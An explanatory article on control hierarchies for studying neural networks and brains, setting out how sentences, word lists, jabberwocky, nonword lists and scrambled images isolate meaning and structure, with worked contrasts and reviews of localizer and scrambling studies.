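# Graded control stimuli for text and image models: what each step of degradation isolates

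## Why researchers compare intact inputs with degraded ones

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing a very large number of intermediate values. To find out which values serve a particular capability, such as recognising objects or following grammar, researchers often use a procedure from psychology and brain imaging. They run the network on ordinary inputs and on inputs with something removed, then look for where in the network the values differ. The altered input is called a control stimulus, and it keeps some properties of the intact input but lacks the one under study. For example, shuffling the words of a sentence keeps the words but disrupts the sentence's structure. Cutting a photograph into tiles and rearranging them has a similar effect.

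Researchers often degrade the input in steps, so that each control keeps a little less structure than the one before. Such a set of controls is called a control hierarchy. Each step is meant to remove one kind of structure, but this is the hardest part to achieve, because removing one kind from a sentence or a picture tends to disturb several others.

### Units, activations and tokens

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of blocks. Each block updates every list, partly by using the lists of other tokens. Here, a unit is one position in the list at the output of one block, and its activation is the number at that position for a particular input.

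The counts are large but manageable. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, give the example of LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 blocks and lists of 4,096 numbers, which makes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. (The "8B" in the name refers to the model's eight billion parameters. Parameters are the weights that training fixes, whereas activations change with every input.)

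A sentence of twelve words has at least twelve tokens, and every unit has an activation at each token, so researchers need a rule for reducing these to one number per sentence. When AlKhamissi and colleagues look for language units, they use the activation at the last token. This makes sense in a model that works from left to right, because only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. For units that might serve reasoning or social inference, they average over all the tokens. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses the last token and ignores the sign of the activation, so a strongly negative number counts as a strong response. It also repeats the search inside the blocks, at the outputs of their component modules. Researchers could make other choices, so "the units that respond to sentences" always means the units that respond under a particular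 set of rules.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, arrange their units in grids. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, and the results form a grid of numbers called a channel. A unit is one position in one channel. In the first layer, a unit's activation is high when a small patch of the image matches the filter's weights, for instance when the patch contains an edge at a certain angle. Later layers slide their filters over the previous layer's channels, so their units depend on larger patches and more complicated patterns.

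Researchers who localise a capability to units claim that an identifiable subset of a network's units carries it. If so, those units should respond more strongly when an input requires the capability, and the network should lose the capability when researchers silence them (ablation). Comparing intact with degraded inputs directly tests only the first prediction.

The tool for that first part is a localizer, which combines a fixed set of stimuli with a contrast. The contrast is the difference between a unit's responses to two conditions. Neuroscientists developed localizers because anatomy does not reliably predict function. In *The language network as a natural kind*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) explain that the brain areas that respond to language vary between people in size, shape and position, and lie right beside areas that do other things. Averaging many brains point by point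 therefore blurs neighbouring areas together. Instead, researchers scan each person during a standard comparison, most often sentences against pronounceable nonwords, and take whatever responds more to the sentences as that person's language areas.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to artificial networks. There is no reason to expect the 2,000th unit of block 14 in one model to correspond to the 2,000th unit of block 14 in another, even where both exist, but researchers can run the same test on both models. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave every model in their study the same 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, each twelve items long, and selected the units whose responses differed most between the two sets. A person in a scanner typically sees 96 of each. Researchers can use the test without committing to a theory of the brain. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms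 dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes the leading account of the human language network as somewhat controversial and takes no position on it.

### Subtraction and pure insertion

The logic of a contrast is subtraction. Take a condition A and a condition B that resembles A in everything except one ingredient, measure the response to each, and credit the difference to the ingredient:

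response to A − response to B = contribution of whatever A has and B lacks

The subtraction method is older than brain scanners. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004) traces it to Hermann von Helmholtz, who found in 1850 that nerve impulses travel at only about 30 metres a second. Franciscus Donders then applied the method to thought. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) quotes his 1868 account of inserting an extra mental step into a task and measuring how much longer the task took. People take longer to press one of two keys, depending on which light comes on, than to press a single key when a light comes on, and Donders took the difference to be the time needed to choose.

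Brain imaging researchers adopted the method in the 1980s, measuring blood flow instead of reaction time. Petersen, Fox and colleagues (1988), in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*, measured regional blood flow while people processed single words that they heard or saw. *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, by the same five researchers, reports that some areas are active when people only see or hear words, others when they speak, and others when the task makes demands on meaning or attention. Friston and Price (2011), in *Modules and brain mapping*, cite the 1988 study as an example of the approach used in most early brain mapping, in which researchers added a process to a task, subtracted the activity evoked by the simpler task, and attributed what remained to the added process.

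Subtraction assumes that adding a component to a task leaves the rest of the processing unchanged, which psychologists call pure insertion. Donders's difference in reaction times equals the time taken to choose only if people see the light and move a finger exactly as fast when they have to choose as when they don't. In the notation of Alexander and colleagues, the full task produces activity A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ, the baseline task produces A₂ + … + Aₙ, and subtraction leaves A₁. If A₂ changes when A₁ is present, subtraction leaves A₁ plus that change, and the two can't be separated from the result alone.

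Donders saw the problem himself. He compared it to entering a room from two different sides to do something there, and said one should not expect to leave by a third door after the same interval in both cases. Sanders notes in *Reaction processes* that the hypothesis still had not had a serious experimental test a century later, when Saul Sternberg proposed an alternative in 1969. In brain imaging, the standard objection came in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), which argues mainly that pure insertion does not hold for the way neurons carry out cognitive processes. Friston and Price later described their own first misconception as the belief that one can simply assign an activation to the added process.

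Their remedy is to vary two ingredients independently and check whether they interact. In text, the ingredients can be meaningful words and grammatical structure. A sentence has both. A word list has real words in an order that forms no sentence. A jabberwocky sentence keeps the structure but replaces nouns, verbs and other content words with invented ones. A nonword list has neither ingredient. Suppose a unit responds at 10 to sentences, 6 to word lists, 5 to jabberwocky and 4 to nonword lists. Adding structure raises the response by 10 − 6 = 4 when the words are real, but by only 5 − 4 = 1 when they are invented. The difference of 3 between these increases is the interaction, which would be zero under pure insertion. A researcher who tested only sentences and word lists would find the increase of 4 but could not tell that it depends on the words being real.

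In *Neural correlate of the construction of sentence meaning*, Fedorenko, Scott and colleagues (2016) recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while epilepsy patients read strings of eight words or nonwords. They used half of the data to choose 51 electrodes in four patients and measured the responses in the other half. Activity climbed throughout sentences. During word lists and jabberwocky it climbed over the first three positions and then fell back, and during nonword lists it did not climb steadily. Fedorenko and colleagues interpret the climb as the building of a combined meaning, which requires both word meanings and grammar. This seems more natural than crediting the late climb to grammar alone, as subtracting word lists from sentences would, because jabberwocky has grammar but lacks the late climb. The sample is small, and the test comparing the build-up in sentences with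 that in word lists fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.054).

There is no reason to expect pure insertion to hold any better in artificial networks. Their layers apply nonlinear functions, so the response to two ingredients together need not equal the sum of the responses to each. Language models do avoid some problems that arise with human participants. When Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010) introduced the sentence-and-nonword localizer in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, they had to run a second experiment with a memory task, in case readers had merely found the sentences more interesting. Boredom is not a concern with a language model, and its instructions do not change between conditions. Friston and Price regard keeping the task constant while varying several properties of the stimulus as a way around pure insertion. If only one property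 varies across two conditions, a constant task still leaves a single difference and no way to check for an interaction.

### From one control to a series

The crudest control for a sentence is a string of random characters. If a unit responds more to the sentence, it may be sensitive to the letter combinations that English allows, to real words, to grammar or to meaning. It may also be responding only to familiarity, since the network was trained on millions of sentences and very little random text. Better controls do not remove this last problem, which needs separate treatment. Because the sentence and the random string differ in all these ways at once, subtracting one response from the other measures only the combined effect.

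Brain researchers faced the same difficulty. Fedorenko and colleagues note in the 2010 paper that clinical studies had often compared reading a short text with looking at a cross on a screen. Such broad comparisons produce strong activations, but plausibly include regions with no special role in language. Using pronounceable nonwords as the control removes much of this extra activation, because the nonwords match the sentences in low-level properties and engage the sounds of words without their meanings. The remaining difference still combines word meaning and sentence structure. The researchers deliberately kept both because they wanted a difference large enough to detect in one person in a short scan.

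*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses a narrower comparison, between grammatical sentences and ungrammatical counterparts, a contrast like "the keys are here" against "the keys is here". The two versions differ very little, so there are few other differences that could be mistaken for an effect of grammar. However, a small change in the input may change the units' activity only slightly. The comparison also leaves most of the original question unanswered, since both versions contain real words in something very like a sentence.

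A series of controls is a way to have both the large difference and the small ones. Write S, W, N and R for a unit's average response to sentences, word lists, nonword lists and random characters. Then

S − R = (S − W) + (W − N) + (N − R)

and the large difference splits into a step for sentence structure, a step for real words and a step for word-like spelling. The equation holds for any unit whatever, since the middle terms cancel. The labels on the steps are what need defending, and each of them is a small subtraction with its own assumption of pure insertion. The benefit is that a mistake in one label now affects one step and not the entire result. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* makes the more general point that a variety of controls gives more confidence than one about what an activation is specific to, and cites Nancy Kanwisher's work on the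 brain's response to faces as the classic demonstration.

The table lists the main conditions for text and images. The examples for the first four text conditions come from the 2016 study by Fedorenko and colleagues.

| Condition | Example | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | | |
| Sentence | THE RED BALLOON ROSE UP INTO THE CLOUDS | Everything | Nothing |
| Word list | STOOD THE TIED CANDLE INTO SHED THE QUICKLY | Real words and their individual meanings | Sentence structure, combined meaning |
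| Jabberwocky | TOMAL HOTHED THE BLESPY NULO DURING THE VAYLANT | Function words, endings, grammatical order | Meanings of the content words, combined meaning |
| Nonword list | PIV WUBA WOS PAFFING DEBON TRIENED LE KIF | Pronounceable, word-like spelling | Word meaning and sentence structure |
| Random characters | XQ VZKT RWPJ BD GFHQX | Length, the set of characters | Word-like spelling and all of the above |
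| **Images** | | | |
| Intact photograph | A dog on a lawn | Everything | Nothing |
| Diffeomorphic distortion (a smooth warp) | The same photograph, as if on a stretched rubber sheet | Which parts adjoin which, most local colour and texture | Exact shapes, straight lines, proportions |
| Block scrambling | Square tiles of the photograph in random order | The contents of each tile | The arrangement of the tiles, the outline of the dog |
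| Texture synthesis | Patches of fur and grass with no dog | Chosen summary statistics of the original | Layout and whole objects |
| Phase scrambling | A cloudy haze | The amount of contrast at each scale and orientation | Edges, contours, positions |

The conditions in the rows can be only partly ranked by how degraded they are. A sentence has everything that a word list has and more, and a word list has everything that a nonword list has and more. But neither word lists nor jabberwocky can be called more degraded than the other, because each keeps what the other loses. The text conditions therefore form a diamond, with the sentence at the top, the nonword list at the bottom, and word lists and jabberwocky side by side between them. Two image conditions are related in a similar way. Block scrambling preserves every tile exactly but destroys the arrangement, while a smooth warp preserves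 the arrangement but bends every piece.

Researchers have to measure which of two degraded inputs, such as word lists and jabberwocky, evokes the larger response, and the result can depend on the instrument. In functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen, the human language areas respond about equally to both. In the 2016 electrode recordings, all four patients responded more strongly to word lists.

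## Sentences, word lists, jabberwocky and nonwords

All four text conditions can start from a single sentence, such as "the dog chased the cat all day long", which Fedorenko and colleagues used in their 2010 study of the language localizer. Shuffling its words gives a word list, such as "day cat the chased dog long the all". Jabberwocky keeps the original word order but replaces the content words with pseudowords (pronounceable strings that follow English spelling but mean nothing). The 2010 version, "the gou twuped the vag all lus rall", keeps the function words "the" and "all" and the past-tense ending on "twuped". Applying the same shuffle to the jabberwocky gives a nonword list, "lus vag the twuped gou rall the all".

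| Property | Sentence | Word list | Jabberwocky | Nonword list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of content words | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Order that forms a sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Function words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grammatical endings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| English-like spelling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of words | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Only the first two rows vary across conditions. Function words and endings appear in every condition, so jabberwocky differs from its nonword list only in how these pieces are arranged.

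Fedorenko and colleagues (2010) used a more careful procedure than this shuffle. For their first experiment, they wrote 160 twelve-word sentences, divided them into two sets of 80, and made word lists by scrambling the words across all the sentences in a set. To make pseudowords, they cut the content words into syllables and recombined them, giving each pseudoword as many syllables as the word it replaced. If a syllable was itself an English word, they changed one speech sound in it. They then scrambled the jabberwocky across each set to make the nonword lists. Words and pseudowords did not differ significantly in number of letters (p = 0.11) or in how common their pairs of adjacent letters are (p = 0.29). These results don't prove that the two groups match, but reusing the syllables makes a large difference in spelling unlikely.

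The second experiment used new eight-word sentences made of words of one or two syllables, because people had struggled to read long nonwords in 350 milliseconds. Everything appeared in capitals without punctuation, since a full stop would have distinguished the sentences and jabberwocky from the lists. Speech is harder to control in this way. In the third experiment, a speaker recorded the sentences and jabberwocky with somewhat exaggerated intonation and read the lists as a continuous stream, so the spoken sentences and jabberwocky differ from the lists in intonation as well as structure.

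### The human response profile

Fedorenko and colleagues took these conditions from earlier work, citing ten studies that compared sentences with nonwords or something similar. They added a standardised version, a localizer that finds an individual's language areas in 15 to 20 minutes of scanning, and other researchers widely adopted it. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* combines scans of 806 people who took one of ten versions of the localizer, each comparing sentences with a degraded control.

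In the 2010 study, word lists and jabberwocky were a side question, and the results are in an appendix. The researchers chose 13 brain regions that respond more to sentences than to nonwords, then measured responses there in 25 people, using data from each scan that they had not used to choose the regions. In most regions, sentences gave the highest response and nonword lists the lowest, with word lists and jabberwocky in between. The two middle conditions differed reliably from each other in only one region. Shain and colleagues (2024) found the same order in later brain data. AlKhamissi and colleagues reproduce those data and report a similar pattern in the language units of language models.

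The language areas responded more weakly in the conditions that people found harder, whereas effort should produce stronger responses. In the second experiment's memory task, people saw a word or nonword after each string and decided whether it had been in the string. They were right 98.4% of the time for sentences, 91.8% for word lists, 88.0% for jabberwocky and 85.5% for nonword lists.

### The two-by-two design

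The four conditions cross two ingredients, word meaning and sentence structure. Let S, W and N stand as before for a unit's mean responses to sentences, word lists and nonword lists, and add J for jabberwocky. Each ingredient can then be measured twice, once with the other ingredient present and once without it, and averaging the two measurements gives its main effect:

meaning effect = ((S − J) + (W − N)) / 2

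structure effect = ((S − W) + (J − N)) / 2

interaction = (S − W) − (J − N) = S − W − J + N

S, W, J and N are the measurements for sentences, word lists, jabberwocky and nonwords. The interaction is the extra effect that structure has when the words are real, (S − W) − (J − N). It equals the extra effect that real words have when there is structure, (S − J) − (W − N), because both expand to S − W − J + N.

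Suppose the responses are S = 10, W = 6, J = 5 and N = 3. The meaning effect is (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, the structure effect is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, and the interaction is 10 − 6 − 5 + 3 = 2.

The usual localizer contrast is S − N, here 10 − 3 = 7, which is exactly the sum of the two main effects. This is true for any four numbers, because adding the two formulas makes W and J cancel. The contrast therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from meaning and how much from structure. Five invented units with the same S − N show how much the contrast leaves open:

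| Unit | S | W | J | N | Meaning effect | Structure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to word meaning only | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Responds to structure only | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Adds the two | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Worked example | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Needs both at once | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

A localizer based on S − N would rank all five units equally. The main effects also need careful interpretation. In the last row, neither real words in a list nor grammar without real words changes the unit's response, yet the unit has two sizeable main effects, which come entirely from its response to sentences.

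The difference between the middle conditions, W − J, equals the meaning effect minus the structure effect. In the worked example, this is 6 − 5 = 4 − 3 = 1. So when a brain region responds equally to word lists and jabberwocky, as most did in 2010, its two main effects are equal, though both might be large.

None of the 13 regions showed a significant interaction. This is consistent with pure insertion, in which the language areas simply add a response to words and a response to grammar, but the test could have missed a real interaction for two reasons. First, if the four means are independent and equally noisy, the interaction has twice the standard error of either main effect, so 25 people may be too few to detect a modest one. The second and more troublesome reason is that the middle conditions may be contaminated. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that word lists may engage some structural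 processing, and jabberwocky some processing of word meaning. Either would raise the response to a middle condition, which could hide a real interaction without changing the main effects. If W and J in the worked example each rise by 1, to 7 and 6, the interaction falls from 2 to 0 while both main effects stay the same.

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude from the middle conditions that neither unconnected words nor grammatical structure alone can produce as strong a response as a sentence. That conclusion is fair, but a purely additive region would show the same pattern, as in the third row of the table.

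Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. In the worked example, real words double the response both with structure (from 5 to 10) and without it (from 3 to 6), so taking logarithms would remove the interaction. The unit that needs both real words and structure would keep its interaction on any scale that preserves the order of the responses. An interaction that is small compared with the main effects may therefore reflect the choice of scale more than how a network combines words.

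By the same arithmetic, word meaning added an average of 8.35 percentage points to the 2010 memory scores, and structure added 4.55. Structure helped people remember real words (by 6.6 points) more than pseudowords (by 2.5), an interaction of 4.1 points. Accuracy on sentences was close to 100%, which left little room for a larger interaction.

### What each comparison measures

Researchers often report a single pair of conditions, so it helps to know what each pair is for. The values come from the worked example.

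| Contrast | Value | Target | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S − N | 7 | Word meaning and structure together | Combined meaning, familiar words |
| S − W | 4 | Structure among real words | Combined meaning, phrases that survive in the list |
| S − J | 5 | Word meaning within a sentence | Combined meaning, familiar words, grammatical knowledge about particular words |
| W − N | 3 | Word meaning without a sentence | Associations between words, familiar words |
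| J − N | 2 | Structure without word meaning | Guesses about what the pseudowords mean |
| W − J | 1 | Meaning effect minus structure effect | Extra visual work on unfamiliar strings |

Every contrast that involves sentences includes combined meaning, such as the fact that the dog did the chasing, because only sentences convey it. Combined meaning depends on both word meaning and syntax. If a unit responds to it, the response should appear as an interaction between the two, provided that the word lists have no syntax and the jabberwocky has no word meaning.

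Jabberwocky does not completely isolate structure, because grammar itself carries some meaning. Fedorenko and colleagues give the example "the blay florped the plonty mogg". A reader has no idea what a blay is, but knows that it did something to a mogg and that the mogg was plonty. The grammatical frame shows which pseudowords are things, actions and properties, and which thing acted on the other. J − N therefore includes a little meaning as well as structure.

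Pseudowords can also carry meaning. The example of jabberwocky in the paper by AlKhamissi and colleagues contains "melivered", which is hard to read without thinking of "delivered", and "messed", which is an English word. *Testing the unitary theory of language lateralization using functional transcranial Doppler sonography* illustrates its jabberwocky with "The tarben yipped a lev near the kruss", where "yipped" is also an English word. One slip hardly matters in a set of several hundred items, but a method that regularly produces near-words would raise J and N, and so understate the effect of meaning.

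Removing word meanings may also change how people process grammar, which is a more serious problem. *Neurodevelopment for syntactic processing distinguishes childhood stuttering recovery versus persistence* reviews experiments that measured electrical activity at the scalp as people encountered grammatical errors. Such errors usually produce a P600, a positive shift in voltage roughly 600 milliseconds after the offending word. Two such studies found a weaker P600 in jabberwocky than in English. If people process grammar less thoroughly without real words, J − N underestimates what structure contributes to an ordinary sentence. Fedorenko and colleagues cite other experiments in which structural effects looked similar in jabberwocky and real sentences, and take them to suggest that the processing is similar too. The question remains open, and is a language-specific form of the pure insertion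 problem.

Part of the explanation may be that real words carry grammatical information. English speakers know that "chase" takes an object, but they have no such knowledge about "twup". *Effects of Structure and Meaning on Cortical Tracking of Linguistic Units* addresses this with extra conditions, including syntactic prose, which has real words and correct grammar but makes no sense as a whole, like Noam Chomsky's "colourless green ideas sleep furiously". Electrical brain activity followed the phrases in speech more closely for ordinary sentences than for jabberwocky or word lists, but did not differ consistently between ordinary sentences and syntactic prose. This suggests that jabberwocky lacks something besides sensible meaning, plausibly the grammatical information that real words carry. Syntactic prose is therefore a useful additional control where S − J is large.

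Word lists have the opposite weakness, because they can contain unintended structure. Two of the lists from 2010 contain "the leaves" and "seen asleep", which both work as phrases. Readers can also combine words by association, without any grammar. Someone who sees "dog", "cat" and "chased" in any order will probably imagine a dog chasing a cat, because that happens more often than the reverse. This raises W, so S − W underestimates the effect of structure and W − N overestimates the effect of individual word meanings.

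Law and Pylkkänen (2021), in *Lists with and without Syntax*, used lists in both conditions. They placed the same three nouns, such as "lamps, dolls, guitars", either inside a sentence about an eccentric man who hoarded them or in a longer list of unrelated nouns. Neighbouring nouns don't form a phrase with each other in either condition, and only the sentence places them in a larger grammatical structure. Magnetic recordings showed more brain activity for the nouns in the sentence condition, about 250 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared. However, the words before the nouns differ, and the sentence also gives the reader a situation to think about, so the effect may not be due to grammar alone.

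### Choices in construction

Experiments that contrast sentences with word lists can build their lists quite differently, and the choice with the clearest consequences is whether to keep the function words. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, built the four conditions from 750 human-written sentences and dropped the function words from both the word lists and the nonword lists. This would shorten "the dog chased the cat all day long" from eight words to five. Sentences and word lists (S − W) then differ in word order, function words and length, as do jabberwocky and nonword lists (J − N). The structure effect therefore combines all three differences, and a unit that responded only to the word "the" would look like a detector of sentence structure. The meaning effect avoids this problem because sentences and jabberwocky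 both have function words and the two kinds of list both lack them.

Fedorenko and colleagues kept the function words to avoid this. However, fragments of structure then survive even among nonwords. For example, "the malvite", from one of their nonword lists, reads as a noun phrase. Keeping function words therefore tends to make the structure effect too small, while dropping them tends to make it too large. Underestimating the effect is safer for someone who wants to claim that a unit responds to structure.

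Researchers also have to choose whether to shuffle words within sentences or across them. Wu and Khosla shuffled within each sentence, so each list has exactly the same content words as its source and the two can be compared item by item. However, the words still share a topic, which encourages the guessing described above. Fedorenko and colleagues mixed words across sentences, which breaks up the topics. The words then match only over the whole set, and comparing sentences with lists also compares words that belong together with words that do not. When Wu and Khosla repeated their analysis on stimuli that another team had mixed across sentences, word lists, jabberwocky and nonword lists differed less from one another. The two sets also consist of different sentences, so mixing may not fully explain the change.

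A stricter shuffle sorts the words by grammatical class. *From Language to Language-ish* (Hashemzadeh, Kaufeld and colleagues, 2020) used ten-word Dutch sentences, including one that means "tall men build houses and the sweet dogs bring boards". The word list for that sentence is, in translation, "boards men houses dogs the and build bring tall sweet". Hardly any phrases can form when all the nouns come first and the adjectives last. However, every list follows one of only two word-class orders, so the lists have their own regularity, and four nouns in a row look rather like an inventory. The jabberwocky version of the sentence replaces "huisjes" (little houses) with "raasjes", which keeps the plural diminutive ending.

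Hashemzadeh and colleagues made their pseudowords with Wuggy, a program by Emmanuel Keuleers and Marc Brysbaert that Wu and Khosla also used. *Constructing Pseudowords with Constraints on Morphological Features* describes how Wuggy splits each syllable into an opening, a vowel and a close, such as d, o and g in "dog". The program uses a dictionary of the language to find which pieces can follow each other, then chains them into new strings. The user supplies a real word as a model, and Wuggy looks for strings with similar pieces and similarly common transitions between them. Chaining avoids the need to generate every legal combination of syllables, which would be unmanageable for longer words.

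The output still needs screening. *Why 'piss' is ruder than 'pee'?*, a study of German, used Wuggy to generate five pseudowords for each of 1,500 common nouns. The researchers threw out candidates only one letter away from a real word. They then removed 187 more that resembled real words in spelling or sound, such as "absads", which sounds like "Absatz" (paragraph), and 190 with awkward or illegal letter combinations. That left 1,123. *The English Pseudoword Lexicon Project (EPLeP)* produces what it calls simple pseudowords by excluding any string that ends in "s" or in one of a set of suffixes, because readers might read the ending as grammatical. This makes sense for a list of isolated nonwords, but jabberwocky needs those endings, so anyone who starts from simple pseudowords has to add them back.

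In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) made jabberwocky sentences to test whether tools for reading grammar out of a language model also rely on word meaning. The tools did worse on the jabberwocky. To make it, they started from the ARC Nonword Database, which has 358,534 one-syllable English pseudowords, and took a subset that an earlier researcher had checked by hand for plausibility. They added regular English endings by rule, which gave 1,361 forms, and swapped these into sentences from the web wherever the grammatical category matched. Unlike Wuggy, this method picks replacements at random within a category, so a short word can replace a long one and change the sentence's length in letters. It also leaves any word without a match in place. The verb forms on their list are all non-past, so "chased" would apparently have stayed a real word.

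For a language model, length in tokens matters more than length in letters, but none of these methods controls how a model splits a pseudoword into tokens.

Wu and Khosla also replaced just one noun, verb or adjective with a pseudoword. "The gou chased the cat all day long" keeps its structure and nearly all of its meaning, and the context suggests that a gou is an animal. In principle, such replacements can show whether a unit depends more on nouns or on verbs, which full jabberwocky cannot. Their effect is easy to underestimate, though. When Wu and Khosla compared how similarly different models represent a set of sentences, one pseudoword reduced the similarity far less than replacing every content word did. But they had averaged each model's activations over all the tokens of a sentence, which would dilute a change confined to one word. The activations at the replaced word and the words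 after it would better show what that word contributed.

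## Scrambling word order by different amounts

A word list keeps none of the original sentence's order, but many intermediate versions keep some of it. Researchers control how much remains by choosing what to shuffle. Shuffling the letters inside each word leaves the words in order but ruins their spelling, so it tests word recognition more than order. Shuffling the sentences of a passage leaves each sentence intact and disrupts only the story or argument. Within a sentence, researchers can move blocks of several words or swap nearby words, and both methods let them vary the amount of scrambling in small steps.

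### Block shuffles

A block shuffle starts with a block size, n, and has four steps:

1. Remove capitals and punctuation, which would show where the sentence used to begin and end.
2. Cut the sentence into consecutive blocks of n words.
3. Put the blocks in random order, leaving the words inside each block alone.
4. If any block still has the same block after it as before, draw a new order.

A sentence of L words has L − 1 pairs of adjacent words. Cutting it into L/n blocks of n words breaks L/n − 1 of those pairs and leaves L − L/n intact. The table applies this to the twelve-word sentence "the old man who lives next door feeds the pigeons every morning".

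| Block size | Example | Adjacent pairs kept (of 11) | Three-word runs kept (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pigeons lives the every old feeds next who morning the door man | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | door feeds the old every morning lives next the pigeons man who | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | who lives next pigeons every morning the old man door feeds the | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | the pigeons every morning lives next door feeds the old man who | 9 | 6 |
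| 6 | door feeds the pigeons every morning the old man who lives next | 10 | 8 |

Without the fourth step, shuffling would restore some of the broken pairs by chance. With m blocks, it would restore 1 − 1/m pairs on average, which is always fewer than one. This hardly matters when each block is a single word, but with two blocks of six words, half of all draws return the original sentence. The fourth step prevents this but leaves fewer possible orders. Four blocks can take only 11 orders, three blocks only 3, and two blocks only one, with the halves swapped.

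Counting pairs is a crude measure of what survives. In the example, "man" is the subject of "feeds", but the two words fall into different blocks at every block size in the table, even the one that keeps 10 of the 11 pairs. Fixed blocks also split phrases such as "next door", which blocks of six separate even though blocks of four keep it together.

Exchanging the neighbouring words "lives" and "next" breaks three adjacent pairs but moves those two words only one place each, whereas exchanging the two halves of the sentence breaks one pair and moves every word six places. Which version is more scrambled depends on the measure, so a researcher who plots responses against the amount of scrambling has to say which measure they used.

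### From a response curve to a span of context

Researchers can estimate a unit's integration window, the stretch of preceding text that affects its response, by shuffling text in blocks of different sizes and plotting where the response rises. A unit that combines three words at a time should respond little when the blocks are shorter than three words, and more as the blocks get longer.

The rise does not always occur at a block size equal to the window length. Suppose a unit responds to a word only when the two words before it are the same as in the original. Its response averaged over the sentence follows the last column of the table (0, 0, 4, 6 and 8, compared with 10 for the intact sentence). This average first exceeds half its full value at a block size of four, although the unit combines only three words. If the researcher reads the unit only at the last word, the response jumps to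 its full value at a block size of three, because the last three words then always come from one block. Averaging over tokens and reading the last token can therefore give different estimates for the same unit.

The twelve-word sentence also limits how long a window can be estimated. A unit that needs ten words and one that needs thirty would both fail to respond at every block size in the table, so estimating long windows requires passages rather than single sentences.

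Several other things can produce the same rising curve. Longer blocks preserve more familiar combinations, such as "every morning", so a unit that responds to common word pairs will respond more as blocks grow, even if it is insensitive to grammar. Shuffling also changes which words come first and last, so measuring at the last token means comparing the response to "morning" with the response to "man" or "who". One solution is to shuffle only the earlier text and measure the response on the intact ending.

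Block shuffles, like word lists, can contain new phrases by accident. The example with blocks of four contains "next door feeds the old man", a sensible new phrase in which the old man is now being fed. Rejecting shuffles that restore original word pairs does not prevent this, because "feeds" did not come directly before "the old man" in the original. Researchers can average over many shuffles to reduce the effect of each accidental phrase, or choose shuffles in which neighbouring words rarely go together.

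### Scrambled stories and swapped words in the brain

This work follows a design from human brain imaging. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, Lerner, Honey and colleagues (2011) cut a recording of a seven-minute story told on stage into 608 words, 69 sentences or 11 paragraphs and shuffled the pieces. The average piece lasted 0.7 seconds for words, 7.7 for sentences and 38.1 for paragraphs. People also heard the story intact and played backwards, and there were data from 11 people for each version.

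At each point in the brain, Lerner and colleagues correlated one listener's activity over time with the average activity of the other listeners, rather than measuring how strongly the area responded. An area that responds only to the sound of the moment should show similar activity across listeners even when the story is scrambled, while an area that depends on whole sentences should lose that similarity when the words are shuffled.

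Early auditory areas responded reliably to every version, even the backward one. Other areas did so only when sentences were intact, and some parietal and frontal areas only when whole paragraphs came in a meaningful sequence. Lerner and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of time windows, from moments to many seconds. However, correlation between listeners could also fall if an area responds strongly to a shuffled story but differently in each person, because people make sense of it in different ways or stop trying. The researchers also compared the same coordinates across people, which localizers are designed to avoid.

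Researchers have since used scrambling as a localizer. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* uses scans of 12 people who saw part of the film *Dog Day Afternoon* in three versions: intact, in shuffled segments of roughly 7 to 22 seconds, and in shuffled segments of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It labels a point in the brain as having a short timescale if the correlation between viewers exceeds 0.2 in all three versions. This cut-off makes the labels easy to reproduce, but a small change in correlation can change a point's label.

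Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, scrambled word order within sentences in small steps. They took 150 twelve-word sentences from a large collection of British English and made one, three, five or seven swaps, each time exchanging a randomly chosen word with an immediate neighbour. A swap can undo an earlier one, so they also checked how much each result differed from the original.

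By the researchers' count, seven swaps moved an average of only 4.29 words, but 87% of the swaps crossed a phrase boundary. The longest stretch that still made grammatical sense shrank from 12 words to 8.47 after one swap and 4.46 after seven. Sixteen people read these strings one word at a time in a scanner, and a second experiment tested 32. The language areas' response did not fall, even after seven swaps.

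Mollica and colleagues suspected that the areas combine nearby words that go together, in whatever order they come. To test this, they used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability of finding the two words together, and p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities. "Tasty" and "apple" have a high value because they occur together more often than expected from their individual frequencies. Swapping neighbours hardly changes the average value among nearby words. In the second experiment, Mollica and colleagues also scrambled each sentence to make this average as low as possible, and the response fell to the level of an ordinary word list.

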